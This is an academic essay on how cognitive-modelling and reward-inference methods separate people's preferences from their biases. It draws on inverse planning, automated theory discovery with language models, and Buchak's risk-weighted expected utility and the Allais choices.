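Language models now write cognitive models and name their parts. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AutoCog. Its agents express two rival theories as programs, design an experiment for which the theories' predictions differ, recruit participants online and then revise the theory that does worse. In the task studied, people choose between two products using ratings from several experts, each with a stated reliability.

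After ten experiments with 250 participants, the best theory was one that AutoCog named the "Non-linear Subjective Weighting Model". It raises each expert's stated reliability to a power that differs from participant to participant. Suppose an expert with reliability 0.9 recommends product A, while experts with reliabilities 0.7 and 0.6 recommend B. B wins by 1.3 to 0.9 if the exponent is 1, but A wins by about 0.73 to 0.56 if the exponent is 3.

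This is close to a probability weighting function, since it turns a stated number into a decision weight. The word "subjective" suggests a discovery about the participant's mind, but an exponent of 3 could reflect doubts about mediocre experts, a wish to save effort or a misreading of the numbers. Jagadish and colleagues do not claim to know which. They present the theory as an account of how people choose and don't say whether they should choose that way. They also acknowledge that AutoCog checks whether a program runs and predicts the data, but not whether it carries out the theory stated in words, so the name may misdescribe the program whether or not it fits the participant.

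AutoCog's tests on simulated choices show that a theory can predict behaviour well without closely matching the mechanism behind it. When researchers generated noise-free choices from a known strategy, the better of the two final theories predicted behaviour about as well as the true strategy did. Yet a language model judge rated the final theories' mechanisms, on average, only 0.70 out of 1 for similarity to the true one. That average includes the worse theory from each run, so it somewhat exaggerates the gap between predictive accuracy and similarity of mechanism.

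In a second study with people, the experts gave whole-number ratings instead of a yes or no. Two theories had the same average error, 0.018. The first passes the ratings through a "concave utility function", so each extra point counts for less. The second sorts ratings into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Jagadish and colleagues preferred the first because the second made nearly even predictions for 54% of the product pairs, compared with 20% for the first. They describe the first theory's curve both as "utility", which sounds like a fact about what people value, and as "diminishing sensitivity", which sounds like a fact about perception.

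### What evidence could support a name?

A component's name implies something about situations outside the data used to fit the model. If the exponent describes how a person treats an expert's reliability, it should also work with other experts and other products. AutoCog's weighting theory passed a test of this kind, though a modest one, because the data came from an older study that used the same kind of task. Its error was 0.038, compared with 0.054 for a theory that uses reliabilities as stated. Transfer can also be evidence against a name, as when researchers estimate "present bias" from a task that involves no delay.

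Broad transfer alone doesn't identify a mechanism either. Centaur predicts choices across a very wide range of experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* uses the term "ascription fallacy" for concluding from this success that the model works as people do. Because Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to reproduce human choices, a close match is expected, and many different mechanisms could produce it.

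To support this point, the critics gave five general-purpose language models information about a two-stage learning task and measured how well they predicted people's choices. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51, on a scale where 0 is perfect and a coin toss scores 0.69. But when the critics retested two of the models without information about the current trial's reward, their scores worsened to 0.67 and 0.69, about the level of a coin toss. This weakens the comparison, because much of the original fit came from that information.

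The critics also list four features that a standard theory attributes to people doing this task: learning from each reward, planning with the known odds of each transition, holding information between steps and having a limited memory. They credit Centaur only with holding information, which gives it a structural score of 0.17 out of 1. This score depends on accepting that theory and on defining "learning" strictly. Centaur gets no credit for learning because its weights stay fixed, although it receives the full history of earlier trials. The general argument against inferring a model's mechanism from how well it fits the data doesn't depend on the score, and it applies equally to a hybrid model whose parts have been named in advance.

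Interventions provide stronger evidence because they change something that should matter under one name for the component but not under another. Jagadish and colleagues ran a preregistered study in which the same one-point advantage appeared either low or high on the rating scale. Participants chose the option with the low-range advantage 58% of the time, as the theory of diminishing returns predicts. Moving a whole set of ratings upward weakened its effect by only about 3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for that change includes zero. The study compared the theory with three older ones but not with the rival that had tied with it. A rule that counts any rating of at least 1 as satisfactory would also make the same prediction for some of these choices.

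Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, give an example in which two names lead to different predictions. Their system, DisCo, also uses a language model to write cognitive models. In one task, people learn which of three options pays best, and the best option changes every 15 trials. The standard model explains differences between people by separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. DisCo found a better-fitting model with a single learning rate and gradual forgetting of unchosen options. On this account, people differ in how well they remember rather than in how they respond to good and bad surprises. If forgetting is the right name, people should be slower to return to a newly profitable option the longer they have gone without choosing it.

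An experimenter could run a similar test on the ticket buyer by showing them 1,000 draws in which about 50 tickets win. If the weight they give to 5% then fell from 13% towards 5%, that would suggest it reflects a belief, while no change would suggest a taste. Neither result would be conclusive, because some misperceptions survive any amount of experience and a taste for gambling can fade with boredom.

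Data from outside the choices, such as brain scans or psychological tests, can also help show what a component measures. DisCo includes a Validator, which rejects programs that break basic rules, for example by using the choice they are supposed to predict. In a planning task, the parameter for planning ahead in models that passed this check was higher in people with higher IQs and lower in older people, as earlier research would suggest. A parameter for consistent choice, which DisCo writes as β (unrelated to present bias), also rose with IQ, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.17. In one run without the Validator, the model fitted the data better, but its β fell as IQ rose, so β probably no longer measured the same thing.

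Kwon and colleagues reasonably treat such associations as evidence that their models are psychologically meaningful. But a correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation between people, and many differently named parameters could show one that size. Evidence from brain data has a similar weakness. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur's internal states predicted brain activity better after the model was trained on human choices. The critics reply that these states may resemble brain activity simply because the model and the person are doing the same task.

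### Do preferences have to be part of the algorithm?

All of this evidence depends on the assumption that there is a component to name, which a commenter on *Learning human preferences* questioned. The commenter suggested that an agent might run on parameters a, b, c and d, while its preferences are some function f(a, b, c, d) that only onlookers compute. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, but thought they might be a natural abstraction once well defined. The commenter added that a programmer could write an agent that calculates something called "preferences" and immediately deletes it. An observer who found a module with that name would then learn nothing about why the agent acts.

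Another objection under the post was that good programs are modular. Reusing a part makes a program shorter, so a search for simple programs might find the preferences after all. The example was a hockey game in which the teams switch sides for the second period. An observer who has separated what each team wants from how it plays needs to change only one thing. Armstrong replied that the shortest program probably won't be divided in a way that isolates preferences, and that people find it easy to isolate them because they already have a theory of mind. He then allowed that it might be easy for other observers too, and said the question needed empirical work.

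The hockey example is persuasive because the goal changes while the skills stay the same. Similarly, the ticket buyer could be hired to buy gambles for an employer who cares only about average returns. If the buyer still pays 13 dollars for a 5% chance of 100, the bend seems to come from how they plan. If they now pay 5, it seems to come from what they want for themselves. This assumes that the buyer has adopted the employer's goal, and that having a boss does not simply make them more careful.

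In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong goes further and argues that an agent's having certain preferences is a stance people take towards the agent, not a fact about the world, though they take it so instinctively that it feels like a fact. A reader, Veedrac, objected that anyone who denied Veedrac's preference for a happy life over one of pure agony would be factually wrong. Veedrac compared preferences to temperature, where a scale can run in either direction but some things are still hotter than others.

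Veedrac's example is hard to deny, and it makes the sign-flipped decomposition seem like less of a problem in extreme cases. It helps little with the lottery ticket, because the buyer may have no feeling as clear as agony to show whether they value the money or the gamble as a whole.

### When the name is secure

Suppose that research did establish what the buyer's weighting curve is. If it is a belief, the buyer really expects to win 13% of the time, and nearly everyone would call the purchase a mistake because it rests on a falsehood. That verdict depends mainly on the curve being a belief, but it also assumes that the buyer would want to act on accurate odds. If the curve is excitement about a long shot, knowing this tells us much less about whether the purchase is a mistake, because buyers can differ over whether such a feeling is welcome. Even the label "preference" would not be enough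 to settle the question. A smoker's craving is stable, drives behaviour and responds little to evidence, so it could pass many tests for a preference, yet the smoker may still want help resisting it.

Armstrong proposes adding what he calls structural assumptions, which limit how an observer may assign the tags. One is that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. Others are more specific, such as that a red face and shouting indicate anger, or that a particular behaviour shows a bias. In the optimistic case, a program would need only a few of these to find a person's preferences. In the pessimistic case, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even many examples would not separate them. Armstrong insists that someone has to supply these assumptions explicitly, because observation can reveal at most the algorithm. The assumption that a behaviour shows a bias differs in kind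 from the one about speed of change, because it presupposes the judgement that the tags were supposed to help reach.

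## How do systems that infer goals from behaviour decide what counts as an error?

Programs that infer people's goals need assumptions of this kind before they are given any data. Most build these assumptions into a model of how someone with a given goal would act. The usual method is Bayesian inverse planning, which starts with a planner that turns goals into actions and inverts it to infer goals from actions.

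### Running a planner backwards

The observer starts with a prior P(g), the probability of each goal before seeing anything. The action model P(a | s, g) gives the probability that someone with goal g takes action a in state s. After seeing T actions, the observer's probability for each goal is

P(g | a₁, …, a_T) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(a_T | s_T, g)

where ∝ means "proportional to", because the observer rescales the results to add up to 1. The action model is usually the logit rule, which this literature calls Boltzmann rationality or noisy rationality. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a current version, in which the observer infers the agent's beliefs along with its goal.

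Suppose someone chooses a sandwich for lunch over a doughnut and a salad. The doughnut gives 10 points of pleasure and no later benefit to health, the sandwich gives 6 points of each, and the salad gives 1 point of pleasure and 10 of later health. The observer considers two goals equally likely. A relaxed eater counts pleasure and health equally, while a health-minded eater counts each health point twice. An unbiased planner counts later benefits in full, and a present-biased planner multiplies them by β = 0.5. With η = 1, the values and choice probabilities are:

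| Goal | Planner | Doughnut | Sandwich | Salad | Chance of choosing the sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-minded | Unbiased | 10 | 18 | 21 | 5% |
| Relaxed | Unbiased | 10 | 12 | 11 | 67% |
| Health-minded | Present-biased | 10 | 12 | 11 | 67% |
| Relaxed | Present-biased | 10 | 9 | 6 | 27% |

After seeing the same sandwich choice, an observer who assumes an unbiased planner lowers the probability of the health-minded goal from 50% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.67), or about 7%, while one who assumes a present-biased planner raises it to 0.67/(0.67 + 0.27), or about 71%.

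Observing more lunches would not distinguish an unbiased eater who is relaxed about health from a health-minded eater with present bias, because both assign the same value to each meal. An order placed a week ahead could distinguish them, since the health-minded eater would then usually pick the salad. But as with the 100 and 120 dollars, the observer would still have to decide whether the advance order or the lunchtime choice shows the goal.

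### Alice and the doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a program that infers goals and biases together. One reason for writing it was the case of a smoker who wants to quit.

Their agents walk around a small map looking for somewhere to eat. An agent assigns an action a in state s, at a delay of d steps from now, the expected utility

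EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

where U is the utility of what happens in that step, k is the strength of discounting, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. A naive agent, like the one in Skalse and Abate's gym example, predicts a′ as if its later self will discount from today's standpoint, while a sophisticated agent knows that its later self will start counting delay from zero again.

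Alice, a naive agent, takes the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Suppose that k = 1, the doughnut has a utility of 10, and the shop and cafe are four and six steps away. At the start, the doughnut's discounted value is 10/5 = 2, so Alice heads for the cafe only if its utility is above 14 (because 14/7 = 2). One step from the shop, the doughnut's discounted value is 10/2 = 5 and the cafe is three steps away, so she gives in only if the cafe's utility is below 20 (because 20/4 = 5). If she is naive and makes no random slips, the cafe's utility must therefore be higher than the doughnut's, but less than twice as high.

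Evans and colleagues' program similarly infers that either Alice's choices are very noisy, or she is naive and moderately prefers the cafe. Beth, a sophisticated agent with similar tastes, takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

Alice's doughnut counts as a mistake because Evans and colleagues left U undiscounted and put the factor 1/(1 + kd) in the planner, the calculation that leads from U to action. "What Alice prefers" therefore means what she would choose if delay made no difference to her. If they had put the factor in the reward instead, the same walk would be read as a change in preference, from vegetables when she set out to a doughnut ten minutes later. The program learns from the data how steeply Alice discounts, but the discounting stays in the planner regardless of the data.

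Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people saw two earlier trips suggesting that the agent liked the cafe, and then one of the two walks. They rated explanations about yielding to temptation or avoiding it highest. In another, 71 people saw a walk without this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned temptation less often than ordinary preferences or false beliefs, such as not knowing that a closer doughnut shop was open. The program gave its highest scores to the same three kinds of explanation.

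The most direct test used three trips, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the cafe. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, and 54% of 50 people said the same. This agreement is weak support because the reported margin of error of 7 percentage points already includes an even split, and with one answer from each person it should be closer to 14. The two figures also measure different things, since 50 people who were all 59% confident would all have answered "the cafe". Still, the result suggests that many people don't equate what someone chooses most often with what they value most. Evans and colleagues call for an alternative to human judgement as the standard for such programs.

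### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A program that attributes the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, whereas one that accounts for people's tendency to underestimate how long tasks take would infer that the student wanted to finish on time. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner, the process that turns goals into actions, from data.

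Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem shows that a system cannot separate preference from error in a person's behaviour without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and each of their two algorithms adds another assumption.

One algorithm requires some tasks in which the person's reward function is already known. It trains a neural network to predict the person's behaviour from those rewards, so that the network learns the person's biases. It then holds the network fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain behaviour in the remaining tasks. The other algorithm needs no known rewards but assumes the person is close to optimal. It trains the network to imitate simulated rational agents, uses it to make an initial estimate of the rewards, and then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

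Shah and colleagues tested both on 12 kinds of simulated agent, including naive and sophisticated discounters, in mazes of 14 by 14 squares. The score is the share of the available reward that an optimal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% |
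| Learn both, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learn both, with no rational starting point | 2.6% |

The last method predicted behaviour well but recovered almost nothing of value. For the perfectly rational agent, it predicted 72.4% of moves in new mazes, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from a rational planner. So a model can become better at predicting someone while becoming useless as a guide to what they want, much as one would expect from the theorem.

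Using a neural network as the planner also lowered the score. For the rational agent, the algorithm with known rewards scored 86.9%, while an exact planning method scored 98.1%. The exact method assumed perfect rationality. In these mazes, ignoring discounting did little harm, since the method still scored 96.1% for naive discounters, but ignoring noise reduced its score to 8.7% for a noisily rational agent.

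Researchers can easily supply known rewards for a maze, but for lottery tickets they lack the labels to do so, which is also a problem for the newer method of Schwarzer and colleagues.

Assuming near-optimality requires no labels, but it favours the view that the person buys the ticket because they want it. The algorithm first fits the rewards with a rational planner, so it initially treats any regular habit as a preference. A habitual ticket buyer is therefore modelled as liking tickets unless the later joint training changes that estimate.

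### Failed plans

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) attributes errors to limits on how far ahead an agent searches. The modelled agent looks for a plan until it uses up a randomly drawn search budget. It then carries out the partial plan it has found and searches again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

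In one maze, coloured gems lie behind locked doors and each key works only once. An agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, not realizing that it needs to collect two other keys first. It can then no longer reach the gem. A method that assumes agents always reach their goals cannot explain this behaviour. If the method instead assumes that the agent plans with a limited search, it can interpret the behaviour as a failed attempt to get the blue gem.

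In a pilot study, eight people watched ten such episodes and judged which gem the agent wanted. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of the limited-search program and at 0.51 with those of a program that modelled random noise in the agent's actions. Under the second program's model, undoing a step is fairly normal, so in one episode it still favoured the yellow gem after the agent had turned back towards the blue one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested their program on the moves of five human players. Three-quarters of the way through an episode, it ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% of the time in a word-building task.

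The program chooses from a short list of goals, which in the maze contains only the three gems. Wasting a key isn't on the list, so the program can only treat it as a mistake. This seems harmless for gems, but the list also determines whether the ticket buyer made a mistake. Buying the ticket is a failure of planning if the only listed goal is "end up with more money", but it may be a complete success if someone adds "enjoy waiting for the draw".

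### When the model of the bias is wrong

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied what happens when the observer assumes the wrong planner. They began with the Bellman equation, the standard recursive formula for the value of a state, and changed one part at a time to represent different biases. They call a planner irrational if, for at least one reward function, its policy has a lower expected value than the best policy. Under this definition, hyperbolic discounting counts as an error before any data are collected.

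Two of their biases resemble components of a hybrid model. One, "prospect bias", replaces a gain r with log(1 + r) and a loss of the same size with −c × log(1 + r), where c measures loss aversion. They note that this is equivalent to planning perfectly with a different reward function, so it can be read in the same two ways as a bent utility curve.

Another bias raises each probability to a power n and rescales the results so they add up to 1. With n = 0.65, the lottery ticket's 5% chance becomes about 13%, the same weight the bent curve gave it earlier. Chan and colleagues would place this distortion in the planner, as an inaccurate model of how the world works.

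The study used simulated agents because measuring a real person's reward function would itself require assumptions about that person's biases. The main tests used 20 random environments with 10 states and 64 possible reward settings. When the observer treated a biased agent as merely noisy, the inferred rewards could be worse than the prior, so the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour.

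In the lunch example, if the eater is health-minded but present-biased, an observer who assumes the eater plans without bias lowers the probability that the eater is health-minded from 50% to 7%.

When the observer modelled the bias correctly, however, a biased agent could reveal more about its preferences than a rational one. In a driving simulation with four possible reward settings, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so the observer learned almost nothing (0.004 units of information, out of a possible 1.39). A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and the observer gained 0.696 units. Chan and colleagues also found that an observer often did well when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. A rough estimate of β may therefore be enough, provided that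 β is actually part of the planner.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a pessimistic and an optimistic answer to how closely a model must match a person's behaviour. The pessimistic answer is a proof that, when actions vary continuously, a model can be arbitrarily close to the person's true behaviour and still lead to a large error in the inferred reward, with a squared error more than half of the largest value possible. The proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer happens to see, which is unlikely in practice.

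The optimistic result assumes log-concavity. Roughly, this means that making an outcome more rewarding never makes an action less attractive and then more attractive again. In that case,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the model and the person

where c measures how sharply the behaviour identifies the reward. The divergence measures how badly the model predicts the person's actions. Better models of people then tighten the limit on the error.

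Hong and colleagues also limit the divergence that results from a wrong discount factor. For two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a true discount factor of 0.8 and an assumed one of 0.9, their formula gives

2 × 2 × 1 / ((1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.8)) × 0.1 = 20

With a divergence of 20, the model could assign a probability of about 1 in 485 million to something the person always does. The theorem is therefore better grounds for expecting steady improvement than for trusting any particular estimate.

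The experiments are more reassuring. Ten people played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad, and they often crashed because they misjudged gravity. As Hong and colleagues moved their model from near-perfect play towards how these people actually played, its estimate of the pad's position steadily improved. But the researchers had told the players where to land, so there was no doubt about their goal. The theory likewise assumes that the data would identify a single true reward if the model were right.

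*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) defines a model of behaviour as robust to a given mistake if the inferred reward function still has the same best policies as the true one. Assuming perfect rationality is not robust to any mistakes, while assuming noisy rationality is robust to any pattern of noise in which the best action remains the most likely. That condition excludes a present-biased eater who values health but chooses the sandwich more often than the salad, which would serve their goal best.

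Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, except in trivial environments where actions don't affect what happens next. They found this surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. The result is consistent with that of Hong and colleagues, who limit the size of the error, whereas Skalse and Abate require zero error. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies, but they do not prove it.

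### Reward inference in 2025 and 2026

More recent work lets programs estimate a wider range of biases. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, take the reward as given and infer what a driver tends to overlook. Their simulated driver can leave objects out of the mental picture used for planning, and each object included carries a small penalty, so it is sensible to ignore a parked car that doesn't affect the route. A bias is an extra tendency to notice or ignore something, as when a driver from southern California pays no attention to ice.

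In a test with 1,000 simulated drivers, the program estimated a habit of ignoring traffic cones more accurately than a habit of ignoring parked cars. Drivers lost 10 points for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, so their concern for their goal often overrode the habit of ignoring parked cars, which then had little visible effect on their behaviour. If this holds more widely, the errors that matter most may be among the hardest to detect from actions.

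*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates values and biases together for language models playing a repeated game. One set of parameters defines the utility function, and a second describes how utilities lead to choices, including random lapses, a tendency to repeat actions and a mixture of long-range and one-step planning. The discount factor enters at the planning stage, after the program has assigned utilities to outcomes, as it does in Evans and colleagues' work. Joint estimation lets uncertainty about the biases carry over into the estimated preferences, but the researchers decide which parameters belong to which set.

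Other work looks for data that could reveal a bias. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that when a bias distorts a user's actions in a fixed way, a biased user in one environment can be permanently indistinguishable from an unbiased user in another. If the bias depends on the user's beliefs, as confirmation bias does, a system can reveal it by temporarily withholding rewards. This can fail for fixed distortions, and a stable weighting curve seems closer to those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use change over time differently. One of their two assumptions is that the learner has "no regret", meaning that its average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero.

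The question also arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a language model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) notes that this method assumes people choose rationally and in line with their long-term objectives. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts the rationality parameter, the equivalent of η, for each human response. A low value makes a response count for less, so the method depends on judging which responses are biased. Earlier methods used one value for a whole type of situation, which also discounted responses from people who had avoided the bias.

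Some recent systems don't use a hand-written planner. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model to estimate how likely an action would be for someone with a given goal and belief. The standard for sensible behaviour therefore depends on what the language model has learned about people, which is harder to inspect than a discount formula. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses a language model to write short programs that reproduce an agent's behaviour, then weights them by how well they fit. Each program describes the agent's habits as a whole, with no separate goal, so it can predict that someone will buy a ticket without classifying the purchase as a success or a mistake.

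The newer methods can estimate more biases from better-chosen data, but someone must still specify what the person was trying to achieve or which departures are biases. The table shows how each method divides behaviour between reward and planner, and what justifies the division.

| Method | In the reward | In the planner | On whose authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Undiscounted utility of each restaurant | Hyperbolic discounting, false beliefs, noise | The modellers, with weak support from human judges |
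| Shah and colleagues, known rewards | Rewards that fit the learned planner | Any regular gap between known rewards and behaviour | Whoever supplies the known rewards |
| Shah and colleagues, near-optimality | Whatever a nearly rational agent would be pursuing | Departures from rational planning that improve the fit | The assumption that people mostly act in their own interests |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | One goal from a fixed list | Limited and noisy search | Whoever writes the list |
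| Chan and colleagues | Rewards before any transformation | Loss aversion, distorted probabilities, discounting, noise | A definition of rationality as maximizing expected value |
| Hong and colleagues | The goal of the assigned task | Misjudged physics, short-sightedness, incomplete learning | The researchers who set the task |
| Schwarzer and colleagues | Rewards like those in the labelled examples | No explicit planner | Whoever labels the examples |
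| Banerjee and colleagues | The known reward of the driving task | Habits of attention beyond what its costs justify | The researchers who set the task and the cost of attention |
| *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* | Utility of outcomes in the game | Discounting, repetition, one-step planning, lapses | The modellers |
| *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* | Preferences shown mainly by responses rated as more rational | A rationality parameter for each response | Whatever standard identifies a biased response |
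| *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* | Nothing separate | One program for all the behaviour | None needed, since it does not label errors |

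## Could unusual weighting of risk or delay be a value worth respecting?

Chan and colleagues count distorted probabilities and discounting as errors because they define rational choice as maximizing expected value. If that definition is too narrow, some choices that depart from it are not errors. Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about whether it is too narrow, and much of the argument about risk starts from the choices that Allais described.

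### The Allais choices

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak describes two decisions. In the first, a person can have 1 million dollars for certain or take a gamble with an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, the person chooses between an 11% chance of 1 million and a 10% chance of 5 million. Most people take the sure million in the first decision and the 10% chance of 5 million in the second.

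People can give sensible reasons for both choices. In the first decision, gambling could leave them with nothing when a fortune was guaranteed. In the second, they will probably get nothing either way, so lowering their chance of winning by one percentage point seems to matter little when the prize is much larger.

No utility curve fits both choices, as with the earlier version. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires 0.11 × u(1 million) to exceed 0.10 × u(5 million), and the second requires the opposite. The philosopher R. A. Briggs, reviewing Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, lists three possible responses: give up expected utility theory (as Buchak does), call the choices irrational, or redescribe the outcomes so that the theory fits.

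### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak starts with two people who would both rather have 50 dollars than toss a coin for 100. One needs exactly 50 dollars for a bus ticket and has little use for more. The other would enjoy the second 50 dollars as much as the first, but wants to be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory can explain both choices only with a utility curve that flattens out, which misdescribes the second person.

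Buchak cites a result by the economist Matthew Rabin showing that a flattening utility curve explains everyday caution badly. Suppose someone would turn down a coin toss that would lose them 100 dollars or win them 110, however rich they were. Expected utility theory then implies that they would also refuse a toss that might lose them 1,000 dollars, no matter how large the prize, but hardly anyone would refuse every such toss.

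Buchak's alternative adds a risk function, r, to the person's utilities and beliefs. With the outcomes ordered from worst to best, the risk-weighted expected utility (REU) of a gamble is

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

where P₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or better, P₃ the probability of getting x₃ or better, and so on. The person starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability. The function runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never decreases. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

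Buchak's standard example of a cautious person uses the weighting r(p) = p². If each dollar is worth as much to this person as the last, they value the coin toss for 100 dollars at 0.5² × 100 = 25 dollars. If one play of a gamble has probability p of reaching a given level, two independent plays both reach it with probability p². So this person in effect values a gamble at what the worse of two plays would pay on average.

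The table applies this function to the Allais choices, with utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for 1 million and 2 for 5 million. It treats each option as a bet on a number drawn at random from 1 to 100.

| Option | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 | Expected utility | REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | Nothing | 5 million | 1 million | 1.09 | 0.990 |
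| 11% chance of 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | Nothing | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| 10% chance of 5 million | Nothing | 5 million | Nothing | 0.20 | 0.020 |

The gamble scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1, or about 0.990, slightly less than the sure million's score of 1. In the second decision, the riskier option scores 0.020 and the safer one 0.012. With this risk function, both Allais choices follow only if the utility of 5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99 times that of 1 million.

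For some utilities to produce the pattern, the risk function must satisfy

r(0.11) − r(0.10) < 1 − r(0.99)

An extra percentage point must count for more when it raises a probability from 99% to 100% than when it raises one from 10% to 11%.

Buchak holds that the risk function describes how a person pursues what they want, for instance whether they would rather secure something decent or keep open the chance of something excellent. She distinguishes this from the person's beliefs about how likely a prize is and their desire for it. On this view, two people with the same beliefs and the same ends could rank gambles differently without either being mistaken.

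This matters for hybrid models because a component can belong to the planner without being an error. The earlier table of decompositions listed two serious readings of a bent weighting curve, as a planning mistake or as part of the reward. On Buchak's view, the bend belongs to the planning but others should still respect it, so an assistant that "corrected" it would be imposing its own way of taking risks.

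### Should the rest of the gamble matter?

The most direct objection starts from the table, where numbers 12 to 100 pay the same within each decision whichever option the person takes. Without that column, the two decisions are identical. Under the principle of independence, outcomes shared by two options should not affect the choice between them, so a person who takes the sure million should also take the 11% chance. Ahmed sets out the choices this way in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* and remarks that most people's failure to follow the principle may be irrelevant to whether they ought to. Some people, but not all, change their choices once they see the principle.

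In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, a reply to Briggs and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, Buchak answers that the value of part of a gamble depends on the whole gamble. A million on number 1 completes a guarantee in the first decision, but only adds a little to a small chance in the second. Anyone who insists that it must count equally in both is assuming that guarantees don't matter, which is the point in dispute. This seems a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it gives someone who finds independence obvious no reason to change their mind.

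Pettigrew proposes keeping expected utility theory and redescribing the outcomes. For example, "nothing, after passing up a sure million" might be a worse outcome than plain "nothing". But an analyst who can redescribe outcomes without limit can make any behaviour fit the theory, much as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Pettigrew avoids this by using a fixed rule that multiplies each outcome's utility by its decision weight and divides the result by its probability.

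In the gamble above, this recipe assigns new utilities of 0 to winning nothing, 1.09 to winning 1 million and 0.2 to winning 5 million. The gamble's ordinary expected utility is then 0.990, as required, but winning 5 million has a lower utility than winning 1 million. If the original utilities were 1, 2 and 3 instead of 0, 1 and 2, every choice would stay the same, yet the new utilities would be 1.99, 2.18 and 0.3, and winning 5 million would rank below winning nothing. Buchak raises this problem with a different example and concludes that the recipe muddles two separate attitudes. It is therefore easier to treat the bend as part of what someone wants if the reward function applies to whole gambles than if it has to apply to individual outcomes.

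Pettigrew also argues that risk-weighted values are poor estimates. If one bet pays 100 units on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays the reverse, an expected utility maximizer values each at 50, while someone with the risk function r(p) = p² values each at 25. However the coin lands, the first person's squared errors across the two bets add up to 5,000 and the second's to 6,250. Buchak replies that the value of a bet is a judgement of how well it serves someone's aims, not a forecast of what it will pay. That reply can defend a low value that reflects a risk attitude, but not one held because someone actually expects the bet to pay 25.

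### Choices made in sequence

Briggs objects that a follower of Buchak's theory can end up worse off than necessary. Briggs's example is Rhoda, a follower with r(p) = p². Suppose that before Rhoda decides between the sure million and the gamble, someone offers her a small bonus for learning whether the number drawn is between 1 and 11.

If it is not, both options pay 1 million. If it is, she will choose between a sure million and a 10/11 chance of 5 million. She values that chance at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she will gamble. Accepting the information therefore commits her in effect to the gamble, which is worth 0.990 to her now. As long as the bonus is worth less than about 0.01, she does better by her own standards to refuse both the bonus and the information and keep the sure million. But if she had accepted the bonus, heard the information and taken the million anyway, she would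 have been better off than refusing, whatever number came up.

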